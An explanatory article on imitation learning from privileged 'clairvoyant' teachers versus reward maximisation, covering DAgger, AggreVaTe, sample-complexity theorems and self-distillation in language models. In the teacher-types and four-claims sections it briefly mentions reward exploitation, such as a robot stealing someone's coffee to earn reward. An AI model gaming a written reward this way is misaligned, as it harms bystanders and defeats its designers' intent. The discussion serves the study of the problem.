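# Imitating a clairvoyant teacher or maximising reward: sample efficiency and robustness of learned policies

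## What a clairvoyant teacher is and what is claimed for it

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying a demonstrator. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. A clairvoyant teacher, also called a privileged expert or an oracle, is a demonstrator that has information during training that the student will not have in use, such as a map of the building, the exact state of a simulator or the answer to a problem. Roboticists took up the idea in the 2010s, and it has since been applied to walking robots, self-driving cars and language models. Supporters say that copying such a teacher takes much less experience than learning from reward and produces a safer, more robust program.

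### A robot without a map and a planner with one

In *Learning to Gather Information via Imitation*, Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that must map an unfamiliar place with a depth camera before its battery runs out. The robot moves between candidate viewpoints and takes one measurement at each. In their two-dimensional tests, it had 300 viewpoints to choose from, 30 time steps and a limit on the total distance it could travel. Its score was the share of the place's surfaces that its measurements covered.

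The best next move depends on the robot's surroundings. If it has glimpsed part of a ladder and little else is likely to be nearby, it should spiral around the ladder. On a construction site, where objects lie scattered, wide sweeps cover more. A program with the map could plan the route, but the robot would have to work out the probability of every possible map from its measurements so far, which takes too much computing to do while it moves.

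The robot has no map when it is deployed, but for training, Choudhury and colleagues had a collection of known places, most of them simulated, and could give each map to a planner. The planner adds stops one at a time, always choosing the one that gives the most new coverage for the extra distance, and orders them into a short tour. The robot's program then learns to choose stops from which the planner would go on to do well, using only what the robot would have observed.

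That program is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the robot has observed so far to its next action. One run in one place is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, T. The *reward function* R gives each action a number, here the new coverage that a move brings. The map, together with the list of viewpoints already visited, makes up the *latent state* s, of which the robot sees only part. What it does have is its *history* ψ: the places it has been and the measurements it took there. Its *belief* is the probability distribution over latent states given that history. (In the 2016 paper "belief" stands for the history itself, which can trip up anyone who reads it alongside other work.)

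*Exploration* has two meanings here. The robot's task is to explore a building, but in reinforcement learning the word means trying actions whose consequences are not yet known. A reward maximiser must explore in this second sense, and much of the case for a clairvoyant teacher is that its student needs to do so far less.

Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, set both ways of training in a common framework. In slightly simplified notation, reward maximisation looks for the policy

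$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,\psi_t)\sim P(\cdot\mid\pi,t)}\big[\,R(s_t,\pi(\psi_t))\,\big]$$

and imitation looks for

$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,\psi_t)\sim P(\cdot\mid\pi,t)}\big[\,\ell(s_t,\pi(\psi_t))\,\big].$$

Both formulas average over the situations that the student's own policy leads to, which makes the second one *on-policy imitation*. *Behaviour cloning*, the simpler method, averages over the situations that the teacher visited. The formulas differ in the term in the brackets. In *action imitation*, ℓ is 1 if the student's action differs from the teacher's and 0 if it matches. In *value imitation*, ℓ is minus the total reward that would follow if the student took its action and the teacher, using the map, finished the episode. A student that picks a viewpoint almost as good as the teacher's incurs the full penalty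 under action imitation, but under value imitation its loss is barely higher than if it had picked the teacher's viewpoint. Choudhury and colleagues use value imitation.

Their training loop runs as follows. The program draws a map from the collection and lets a mixture of student and planner drive up to a random moment. It then makes a random move and hands over to the planner, which completes the route with the whole map in view. The coverage that this earns becomes the label for that history and that move. After each round the student refits to all the labels gathered so far, and the planner's share of the driving shrinks. (The scheme is an adaptation of AggreVaTe, an earlier algorithm by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell.)

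A reward maximiser has to learn by trial and error that an early action with little immediate reward made a good later one possible. In value imitation, the label for the early action already includes the later reward, because the planner has computed it from the reward function. Choudhury and colleagues define the clairvoyant oracle as a policy that aims to maximise cumulative reward, so their method still depends on reward, but the student learns about it through the teacher's labels.

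### Four kinds of teacher

Whether a written reward is still in play depends on who or what is teaching, and so does the cost of a lesson.

Human demonstrators are the oldest kind of teacher. For example, a person steers a small race car with a joystick, and the policy learns from the recorded pairs of situation and command. People often know things that the sensors do not record, which makes them unintentionally clairvoyant. A major advantage of using them is that nobody has to write down a reward. Choudhury argued in a 2025 lecture, which students wrote up in Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025), that hand-written rewards are tedious, error-prone and "hackable". He gave the example of a robot that earns reward for a cup of coffee and may get one by stealing somebody else's.

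In *Learning by Cheating*, a lecture in the same course, Bagnell says it is hard to get humans to do the task well, produce enough data, or give a numerical score for how good each action would have been. His solution is to make the computer the teacher, a practice he traces to a 2011 experiment with the game Super Mario Bros.

A planner given hidden information, like the one with the map, can produce as many labels as needed and score any action. The same group applied the idea to path search in *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation* (2017). There the student decides which part of a search tree to expand next, and the teacher uses the full map to look up the true remaining cost from every point to the goal. The teacher cannot be used in deployment because of what the paper calls an "information barrier". Ross and Bagnell had earlier imitated planners that were merely too slow to use in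 deployment. In principle, a student could work out everything a slow planner does from the same facts, whereas the planner with the map uses facts the student does not have.

For some tasks no good planner exists, so engineers train the teacher by reinforcement learning in a simulator that provides the exact latent state. Bagnell's example is the legged robot of Lee and colleagues (2020), where a student policy using the robot's own sensors imitates a better-informed teacher policy. Reward maximisation solves the harder learning problem, and imitation transfers the solution to the student. A count of training episodes that excludes the teacher's therefore understates how much training the method needs.

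The newest kind is a language model that is given the solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only a problem, for instance to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds a worked solution ending in 14. Only the student writes an answer, and at every token (a word or piece of a word) both copies assign probabilities to the next one. Training then pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is a form of *on-policy distillation*, as on-policy imitation is called for language models. It needs a correct solution for each problem but no reward.

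It is unclear how much of this last teacher's usefulness comes from clairvoyance. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) removed the solution from the teacher and found that much of the improvement in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, remained. Even a teacher given the answer to a different problem helped. They point out that the teacher scores in the model's step-by-step reasoning mode while the student answers directly, which gives the teacher an advantage even when it sees nothing the student can't. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the informed copy also trains on reward, while staying close to what the uninformed copy would do. This makes it more like the legged robot's teacher than Zhao and colleagues'.

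### The claim and the recipe

In the 2017 paper, Choudhury and colleagues write that researchers have used clairvoyant oracles to improve reinforcement learning because the oracles offer "better sample efficiency and safety". The sentence appears in their review of earlier work, which was mostly on policies that learned from a controller with fuller information. They support the claim about sample efficiency with a theoretical comparison by other researchers and an experiment of their own. They offer no comparable support for the claim about safety, since their experiments measure coverage, search effort and speed of convergence, but not accidents.

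The paper claims "much faster convergence and robustness to poor local minima" compared with reinforcement learning without a model of the environment. A poor local minimum is a mediocre policy where training gets stuck because no small adjustment improves it. Robustness here describes the training process, and the paper makes no claim about how well the finished robot copes with a gust of wind.

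Bagnell's lecture, eight years later, turns the idea into what he calls "a recipe of sorts". The designer builds a simulator and solves for a teacher policy in it, by planning or by learning, with whatever privileged information makes the problem easier. The designer then trains a student on-policy, giving it only the kind of input that the real world will provide, such as camera images, while the teacher corrects it. The trained student is then used in the real world. Training is on-policy because a student trained only on a good driver's demonstrations has no examples from the edge of the road, so it has not learned what to do when its own small errors take it there.

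The recipe also has optional steps that complicate any comparison between imitation and reward maximisation. The engineer may vary the simulator while solving for the teacher, so that the policy has to work under many conditions (*domain randomisation*). The student may learn from the teacher's estimates of value instead of its actions. After deployment, the student may go on to reinforcement learning in the real world. Reward maximisation may therefore contribute to the robot's skill both before and after the imitation. For most such systems, the useful comparison is between a student that learns from a teacher that could see everything and a student that maximises the same reward using only its own limited observations.

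### Four claims that can be tested apart

The claim about *samples* is the easiest to fudge, because a sample may be an episode, a teacher's label or a generated token. Some labels also take more computation than others. In path search, a single run of the planner gives the path cost from every point on the map, which provides the student with many labels. In the mapping task, the planner has to solve a hard routing problem afresh for each label. Theorems can establish how many samples each method needs under stated assumptions. Experiments in simulators and on language models can show whether the difference between methods holds in practice, provided that the comparison includes the computation used to produce the teacher's labels.

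*Safety while training* concerns how much harm the student policy does before it is competent. According to students' notes from Choudhury's lecture, robots working among people cannot explore in the way that reinforcement learning requires. Asking an expert for a label in every situation the student policy reaches can also be expensive and risky, the notes add, because the policy has to get into those situations first. Choudhury's own mapping method makes a random move in every training run. Training on stored maps hurts no one, but neither does maximising reward in a simulator, so the evidence that counts here has to come from robots and vehicles that did some of their learning in the real world.

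Imitating a teacher may also protect against *reward exploitation*, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what its designer wanted. A human teacher offers the clearest protection, because there may be no written reward to exploit, while a planner offers much less. In the mapping task, the coverage score counts a surface as covered whether the camera saw it from close up or from far away, though Choudhury and colleagues mention that one could give close views more weight. A planner that maximises the unweighted score has no reason to go near any surface, so its student won't learn to do so either. Recorded cases of exploitation help show how often reward maximisers go wrong in this way. Finding out whether imitators avoid it requires experiments with deliberately flawed rewards, and arguments about whether an imitator stays within what its teacher would do.

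The remaining claim is that the finished policy is *robust*, both to disturbances such as a shove or a change of light and to situations unlike those in training. Choudhury and colleagues call their student's performance robust across very different kinds of place, but it had trained on each kind. They come closer to testing the claim with a policy that trained on simulated offices and then beat every hand-written rule on scans of a real one. That test included no reward-trained policy, so it is weak evidence about whether imitation produces more robust policies than reward maximisation. Theorems are of limited help because a guarantee usually covers only the conditions that its assumptions describe, so most of the evidence has to come from trials with working machines. A reward maximiser can also use domain randomisation, so a robot that keeps its footing on ice is evidence for the clairvoyant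 teacher only if a reward-trained robot with the same randomisation slips more often.

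## Theorems that reduce imitation to supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program that fits enough labelled examples, all drawn independently from one source, is guaranteed to make few errors on new examples from that source. A *reduction* extends such a guarantee to a different kind of problem. For imitation, it uses how often a student policy predicts the teacher's action to determine how well the student performs over a whole episode. This is difficult because the student's predictions affect what it sees next, so in use its examples no longer come from the source it trained on.

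### Behaviour cloning and the quadratic bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set the problem up as follows. An episode has T decisions, and each action in each state has a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, so it can't exceed T. The teacher is π*. (Choudhury's papers count rewards where these count costs, which only changes the sign.)

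Behaviour cloning trains a classifier on recorded pairs of a state and the teacher's action in that state. Let ε be the probability that the resulting student π̂ disagrees with the teacher, averaged over the states the teacher visits, and let ε_t be the same probability at step t.

Until they first disagree, the student and a deterministic teacher follow the same path. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that the student may be in states that the teacher never visited, where training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case it pays a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps that are left. Adding this up over the episode gives

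$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^{*})\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^{2}\varepsilon .$$

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps lost after a mistake. Researchers call this the *compounding* of errors.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the highest cost any policy can incur. The bound is vacuous in this way whenever T is at least 1/ε. The likely cost is lower but still large. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of a mistake and the student never recovers, it stays on the teacher's path to the end in only 37% of episodes and spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off it. By comparison, a classifier with the same error rate would mislabel one of 100 unrelated photographs on average.

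### DAgger, line by line

More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart round a track that floats in space, and trained a student on the recordings. The student kept falling off however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly identical and showed it nothing about recovering from a mistake. Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

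1. Start with an empty dataset D and any student policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, let a mixture drive: at each step it follows the teacher with probability β_i and the current student π̂_i otherwise.
3. Run the mixture for whole episodes and record the states it visits.
4. Ask the teacher for its action in each of those states.
5. Add the new pairs of state and action to D, and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next student, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D.
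7. After N rounds, return the student that does best in validation.

Usually β₁ = 1, which makes the first round plain behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, β is zero afterwards, so the teacher keeps labelling but no longer chooses the actions taken. The theory requires only that the average of the β_i shrinks to zero.

On the kart track, each round used one lap, and after 15 rounds the student no longer fell off. The other test was the Super Mario Bros. experiment that Bagnell mentions in his lecture. Its clairvoyant teacher was a near-optimal planner with access to the game's internal state, while the student saw only features of the screen image. The cloned student often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right in front of a wall. DAgger's early students got stuck there too, but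 the planner then labelled those situations and later students learned to escape. The best version travelled about 3,030 on stages roughly 4,250 long.

### From quadratic to linear

The proof that DAgger works borrows from *online learning*. There a learner commits to a policy in each round and only afterwards sees the loss function ℓ_i for that round, which an adversary may have chosen. Its *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if this gap, γ_N, goes to zero as the number of rounds N grows:

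$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)\ \le\ \gamma_N .$$

Ross and colleagues define ℓ_i(π) as the rate at which π disagrees with the teacher on the states that round i's policy reached. If we ignore the teacher's share of control, the first sum measures how often each student errs on its own states, which is what matters in use. The second sum, written ε_N, is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve on the pooled data, an ordinary supervised-learning quantity. The average student therefore errs on its own states at a rate of at most ε_N + γ_N, and at least one student does no worse than the average. Refitting to all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex (curved enough to have one well-defined minimum). Its regret shrinks roughly as 1/N, so after about T rounds it adds only a constant to the cost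 of an episode.

It remains to turn errors into costs, by what is known as the *performance-difference* argument. Imagine that the student makes the first t decisions of an episode and the teacher makes the rest. With t = 0 this is the teacher's own performance, and with t = T it is the student's. Raising t by one changes a single decision, in a state that the student has reached, after which the teacher finishes the episode. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected cost of taking action a in state s and leaving all later decisions to the teacher. The T changes add up to

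$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^{*})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{t}_{\hat\pi}}\big[\,Q^{*}(s,\hat\pi(s))-Q^{*}(s,\pi^{*}(s))\,\big],$$

where the average is over the states in which the student finds itself at step t. The equation is exact. If the student and the teacher agree, the term in the brackets is zero. If they disagree, it is at most u, the *recoverability* constant, defined as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. The total is therefore at most uTε, with ε now measured on the student's own states.

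Suppose that a good driver can undo any single mistake at a cost of u = 5. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 5, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. If one wrong turn of the wheel can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, in which case the bound is also 100.

The comparison slightly favours DAgger because the two values of ε measure different things. DAgger's ε may well be higher, since one policy has to fit all the states its students visit, and these are more varied than the teacher's. With only a few episodes per round, the finite-sample theorem also requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 250,000 here before constants, whereas the kart needed only 15. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would lower the theoretical number.

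### AggreVaTe and the imperfect teacher

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, whatever its consequences. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a student learning to drive along a cliff. If the student drives straight over the edge, the teacher becomes very easy to imitate, because from then on it only holds the wheel straight. A method that measures only agreement may therefore settle on driving off the cliff.

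Their algorithm AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) is the one that Choudhury and colleagues adapted for the mapping robot. It keeps DAgger's rounds and pooled data, but each label is now the teacher's *cost-to-go* (the Q* of the equation above) for an action that the program tries out. The loss in round i is

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(1:T),\ s\sim d^{t}_{\pi_i}}\big[\,Q^{*}(s,\pi(s))\,\big],$$

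where t is equally likely to be any step from 1 to T. After enough rounds the student's cost is at most J(π*) + Tε_class. Here ε_class is the average amount by which the best policy in the student's class exceeds the lowest available cost-to-go, over all the states that the students visited. The constant u is absent because each mistake enters the loss at its actual price.

Value imitation also lets the student outperform its teacher. The terms in the performance-difference equation compare the student's action with the teacher's, and some of them can be negative if the teacher is imperfect. Suppose a teacher always turns left at a certain junction and gets home in 10 minutes. If it turned right and then drove as usual, it would take 7. A student that imitates actions learns to turn left. AggreVaTe will eventually try the right turn, let the teacher finish, and learn from the label that turning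 right is faster. These gains are limited to single departures from the teacher's habits. A shortcut that needs two unusual turns in a row may never show up in the labels, because the teacher takes over after the first and drives its usual way.

Each of these labels may require running an episode to its end, whereas DAgger collects T labels from one episode. The guarantee weakens if the program has to estimate costs-to-go by trying random actions and fitting a regression. With four actions and T = 100, an excess squared error of only 0.01 in the predictions allows an extra cost of 40. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first, then refining the result with AggreVaTe.

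A more serious problem arises when the teacher is much more capable than the student. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road with a drop on either side and a longer, safe one. The teacher can drive the short road, so the student learns from its labels to take that road. If no policy in the student's class can stay on it, the student falls, even though it could have driven the safe one.

### What can be learned from n episodes

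These bounds all take ε as given and don't show how many demonstrations are needed to make it small. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this for problems with a finite number S of states, where a policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and time step. A cloned student copies the teacher wherever it has seen the teacher act. After n demonstrations, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state at any given step is on the order of S/n, so the student's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most about ST²/n.

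In the worst case no method can do better, even one that acts for itself in n episodes and asks the teacher for advice along the way. The proof uses a problem with rarely visited states. In a state it has never seen, the student can only guess, and a wrong guess traps it without reward for the rest of the episode. DAgger therefore cannot beat behaviour cloning on every problem. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that the older example of quadratic damage showed only that *some* policy with error ε does badly, and that behaviour cloning solves that example from a single demonstration. They found that a student can beat the worst-case limit if the teacher is deterministic and the student knows exactly how the environment responds to its actions, as it might from an accurate simulator. The shortfall can then be reduced to order ST^1.5/n.

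The teacher could not escape the trap either, whereas in most driving a teacher can recover from a mistake. A sequel, *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), assumes recoverability and shows that interaction then regains its advantage. The shortfall is of order uST/n for a method that can query the teacher, but still ST²/n in the worst case for one that learns only from recordings. For S = 50, T = 100 and u = 1, getting within one unit of the teacher's reward takes on the order of 5,000 interactive episodes or 500,000 recorded ones, ignoring constants.

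### Behaviour cloning without the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, changed the picture again by looking at the loss function that most people already use. The *logarithmic loss* charges the student −log p at each step, where p is the probability that it gave to the teacher's action. Let the student's class contain M policies, one of them the teacher's, let the teacher be deterministic, and let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and R. With J now standing for reward, behaviour cloning from n demonstrations then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

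$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{8R\,\log(2M/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon T affects the bound only through R, the maximum total reward in an episode. If reward comes only from success at the end, R is 1 regardless of episode length. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound on the shortfall grows linearly with T. For a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations reduce the shortfall to a tenth of R, whether episodes last ten steps or ten thousand.

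The reason is that the log losses in an episode add up to the negative log-probability of the teacher's whole sequence of actions, so minimising them selects the policy that makes the whole recorded episodes most likely. This limits the share of *episodes* in which the policy ever disagrees with the teacher, and each of those episodes lowers the total reward by at most R. The share is the same whether the teacher or the policy chooses the actions, since both follow the same path until they first disagree. The older argument used only the average error per step, which doesn't show how errors are spread across episodes. An error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps could mean that one episode in 100 goes wrong at every step, which lowers the average total reward by at most 1. It could also mean that every step of every episode carries a 1% risk of error, and the older bound has to allow for that.

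This is consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues. A table with separate entries for each time step has T times as many entries, so log M grows with T and the quadratic penalty returns. A neural network that uses the same weights at every step (*parameter sharing*) avoids this problem, and nearly all students used in practice share parameters.

For such students, Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1, on which every method falls short by at least order T/n, even if it can query the teacher interactively. Recoverability alone is therefore not enough to make interaction worthwhile. They also give examples where interaction does help. In one, the teacher's first move is random in some complicated way, and the second move can make up for any first move. A student that learns only from recordings has to learn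 the complicated first move, while a DAgger student can get it wrong and learn the easy correction. In another version, the student succeeds only with interactive value feedback of AggreVaTe's kind. Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived. The main guarantee is also weaker when the teacher chooses at random, since the shortfall then shrinks only as 1/√n in the worst case and interaction cannot improve on that in general.

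The comparison also depends on what counts as a sample. Foster and colleagues count episodes, and an interactive episode needs a label for each of its T states. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count single labels. In STAGGER, their variant of DAgger, the teacher labels one randomly chosen state per episode, and the student is updated immediately. STAGGER has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning as long as the ratio of the cost of a live label to that of a recorded one is much less than R/u. If R = 100 and u = 1, for example, STAGGER still has the better guarantee when a live label costs ten times as much as a recorded one.

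| Guarantee | Must the student's class contain the teacher? | Deterministic teacher? | Recoverability? | Shortfall, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, error ε per step | no | no | no | T²ε |
| DAgger | no | no | yes | uTε |
| AggreVaTe | no | no | no | Tε_class |
| Cloning with a table per time step | yes | no | no | ST²/n, times log n if the teacher is random |
| Interaction with a table per time step | yes | yes | yes | uST/n |
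| Cloning with logarithmic loss | yes | yes | no | R log M / n |
| STAGGER | yes | yes | yes | uT log M / number of labels |

A robot's steering angle or motor torque can take any value in a range, so the student's action is always slightly off. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), these errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the system is stable and the teacher is smooth and deterministic, whereas with discrete actions the growth is at most polynomial. Behaviour cloning avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path.

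### When the student cannot copy the teacher

The guarantees for DAgger and AggreVaTe do not require the student's policy class to contain the teacher, but only because the bounds include ε. If no policy in the class can match the teacher, which is called *misspecification*, ε stays large however much data there is. This is normal with a clairvoyant teacher. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a legged robot whose teacher knew the simulator's hidden quantities and a self-driving car that cannot read hand gestures at a junction.

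A misspecified student must make some mistakes, and recordings of a competent teacher do not show which ones are serious. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that the student must practise in the environment. Their method infers a reward from the demonstrations and then runs reinforcement learning from states along the teacher's path, which avoids most of the exploration. It can fail if the student cannot reach those states. For example, a humanoid may learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get there. They therefore also start the student from states that policies within its abilities can reach, and prove that this helps if those states cover the ones the best such policy would visit.

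In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied imitation under misspecification. Comparing whole episodes, they measured how many times further the trained student is from the teacher than the best policy in its class. For behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, this factor is of order T, and in bad cases it is unbounded. An estimator that scores entire episodes against each other keeps the factor constant but takes far too much computation. Methods that add up losses step by step cannot do better than order T. These include at least one early interactive algorithm, so being able to query the teacher during training does not by itself remove the problem. However, the example used to prove this last result has a mismatch of only 2^−T, and they leave open whether the barrier holds for mismatches of a realistic size.

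*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger case for interaction. It considers a teacher that takes a stray action with probability η at each step, and a student that must match what the teacher would do without these slips. The number of recordings that behaviour cloning needs grows as (1 − η)^−(T+2). Over 100 steps, a slip rate of 1% multiplies this number by about 2.8, and a slip rate of 10% by about 46,000. Every method that uses only recordings has exponential growth in the worst case, whereas the number of rounds an interactive student needs grows at most as T². At a 10% slip rate, hardly any recorded episode gets through 100 steps without a slip, so the later part of the clean path is almost missing from the data. An interactive student can reach that part itself, and the teacher's stray labels average out.

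When the student's policy class does not contain the teacher (misspecification), the details of the interactive algorithm matter. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that common on-policy algorithms fail in this setting and gives an algorithm that achieves the best possible guarantee. That algorithm needs full feedback from the teacher, which can require far fewer samples than feedback on actions alone. Another approach, taken in *Learning When to Stop* (2026), is to let the student stop. The guarantee then worsens gradually as the best policy in the class becomes more likely to depart from the teacher at some point in an episode.

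*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) credits Viano and colleagues with a proof that imitation can be efficient even if the student's class does not contain the teacher's policy, provided that the learner can represent the teacher's action values, the Q* of AggreVaTe. This result suits value imitation and helps somewhat when the teacher's choices are intricate but the action values behind them are simple. With a clairvoyant teacher, however, the action values usually depend on the hidden information too. For example, the value of a turn depends on what is round the corner, which the student cannot see.

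## Theorems comparing the samples each method needs

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deeply AggreVaTeD* that imitation can learn exponentially faster than reinforcement learning. A bound on how far a student falls short of its teacher does not show how well a reinforcement learner would have done with the same number of episodes.

### A tree with one best leaf

Their example is a binary tree with K levels and therefore S = 2^K − 1 states. Every episode starts at the root, and the policy goes left or right at each junction until it reaches a leaf. Only the leaves carry a cost, which varies at random around an average that differs from leaf to leaf. With K = 10 there are 1,023 states, nine decisions and 512 leaves. Sun and colleagues measure the speed of learning by *cumulative regret*, the total extra cost over N episodes compared with an optimal teacher:

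$$R_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[J(\pi_n)-J(\pi^{*})\big].$$

(In the analysis of DAgger, regret was an average per round. Here it is a sum.)

A reinforcement learner can try only one of the 512 leaves per episode, and the result gives it no information about the other leaves. If it divides N episodes evenly, it tries each leaf N/512 times, which is too few to distinguish averages that differ by much less than √(512/N). Sun and colleagues prove that any reinforcement learner has an expected regret of at least order √(SN) on some tree of this kind. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 after 100,000 episodes, or 0.1 units per episode.

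An AggreVaTe student gets the teacher's cost-to-go for both actions at every junction it passes. Suppose it goes right at the root in its first episode and learns that the cost-to-go is 0.3 for right and 0.2 for left. The best leaf on the left is therefore better than every leaf on the right, so the student can rule out half the tree, 256 leaves. In the second episode it goes left and rules out half of the remaining leaves at the next junction, leaving 128. After at most nine episodes, only one leaf remains. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the total regret is at most 9, however long training continues. For a tree of any size, the total regret is of order ln S.

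This result depends more on the tree than on value imitation. A single demonstration from the root to the best leaf reveals all nine moves, which is all that behaviour cloning needs. Behaviour cloning and value imitation both need little data from the teacher because someone has already compared the 512 leaves.

Halving stops being safe when the labels are noisy, as they are if the program estimates a cost-to-go by letting the teacher finish the episode a few times. One unlucky estimate could throw away the half with the best leaf in it. For this case Sun and colleagues use a student that keeps a weight on every path and shrinks the weights of paths that look expensive, without setting any to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of order

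$$\ln S\,\Big(\sqrt{N\ln S}+\sqrt{N\ln(2/\delta)}\Big).$$

Regret now grows with √N, as it does for the reinforcement learner, and any advantage lies in the factor in front. With δ = 0.05 and constants left out, the figures are:

| Levels K | States S | Reinforcement learner, at least | Student with noisy labels, at most | Student with exact labels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 32√N | 32√N | 9 |
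| 20 | about 1 million | 1,024√N | 78√N | 19 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 32,768√N | 135√N | 29 |

On the ten-level tree the bounds no longer show any advantage for imitation. On deeper trees the advantage is large even with noisy labels.

### What remains of the gap in general problems

A tree in which every leaf is a separate gamble is about as unfavourable to reinforcement learning as a problem can be. Sun and colleagues also treat general problems with S states, A actions and a horizon of H decisions. With noisy labels, their student's regret is at most of order

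$$H\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{S\,N\ln A},$$

where Q_max is the teacher's highest cost-to-go. They compare this with a bound of HS√(HAN) for a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer had published in 2010. If Q_max is a constant and ln A is small enough to ignore, the ratio is √(HAS). For H = 100, A = 10 and S = 1,000, it is 1,000.

Both of these are upper bounds, so their ratio partly reflects how well people had analysed each algorithm by then. The same year, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a reinforcement learning bound of order H√(SAN), which replaces the older bound's factor of S with √S. They did this by bounding the error in the value of the next state, a single number, instead of the errors in the probabilities of reaching each of S states. Dividing their bound by the imitation bound gives √(A/ln A), which is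 about 2 in the example.

Azar and colleagues assume that the environment responds the same way at every step of an episode, and their bound takes this form only after about H²S³A episodes, or 10¹⁴ in the example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound of √(SAH³N) holds from the first episode, and no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

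That worst case includes problems where even the optimal policy has a cost close to H, whereas Sun and colleagues assume low costs. A fairer comparison uses another of Zhang and colleagues' bounds, H√(SANc*) + SAH², where c* is the expected cost of the optimal policy. If c* is a constant, the long-run ratio is again about √(A/ln A), a small advantage for imitation. The SAH² term reflects a start-up period, which Zhang and colleagues prove is unavoidable. In the example, their bound is no better than the trivial one for roughly the first million episodes, while the imitation bound becomes informative after about 2,300.

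The lasting advantage arises because a label scores all A actions in a state, while a reinforcement learner observes only the outcome of the action it took. A regret ratio of 2 means that the reinforcement learner needs about four times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. But if the labels come from letting the teacher finish the episode, scoring ten actions at each of 100 steps takes up to 1,000 extra runs per episode. The fourfold advantage disappears if those runs are counted as samples.

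Treating Q_max as a constant also favours imitation. Q_max is a maximum over all states, including those reached only through a student's mistakes, and even an excellent teacher may be unable to recover from some of these. So Q_max can be close to H for a good teacher, although Sun and colleagues reason that a teacher with a cost-to-go near H would be no better than a random policy. In that case, the imitation bound becomes H²√(SN ln A). This is larger than Zhang and colleagues' worst-case bound for reinforcement learning whenever H exceeds A/ln A, which is only about 4 for ten actions. This theorem therefore can't show that imitation is faster in such problems, though it is probably not slower.

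The comparison is firmer when we count the episodes each method needs for a given accuracy, because each method's upper bound then has a matching lower bound. Reinforcement learning needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the optimal total reward. In the earlier example, where S = 50, H = 100 and ε = 1, this gives 200 million episodes if there are four actions. The behaviour cloning bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, SH²/ε, gave 500,000 demonstrations. The ratio is AH/ε, so it grows as the required accuracy increases.

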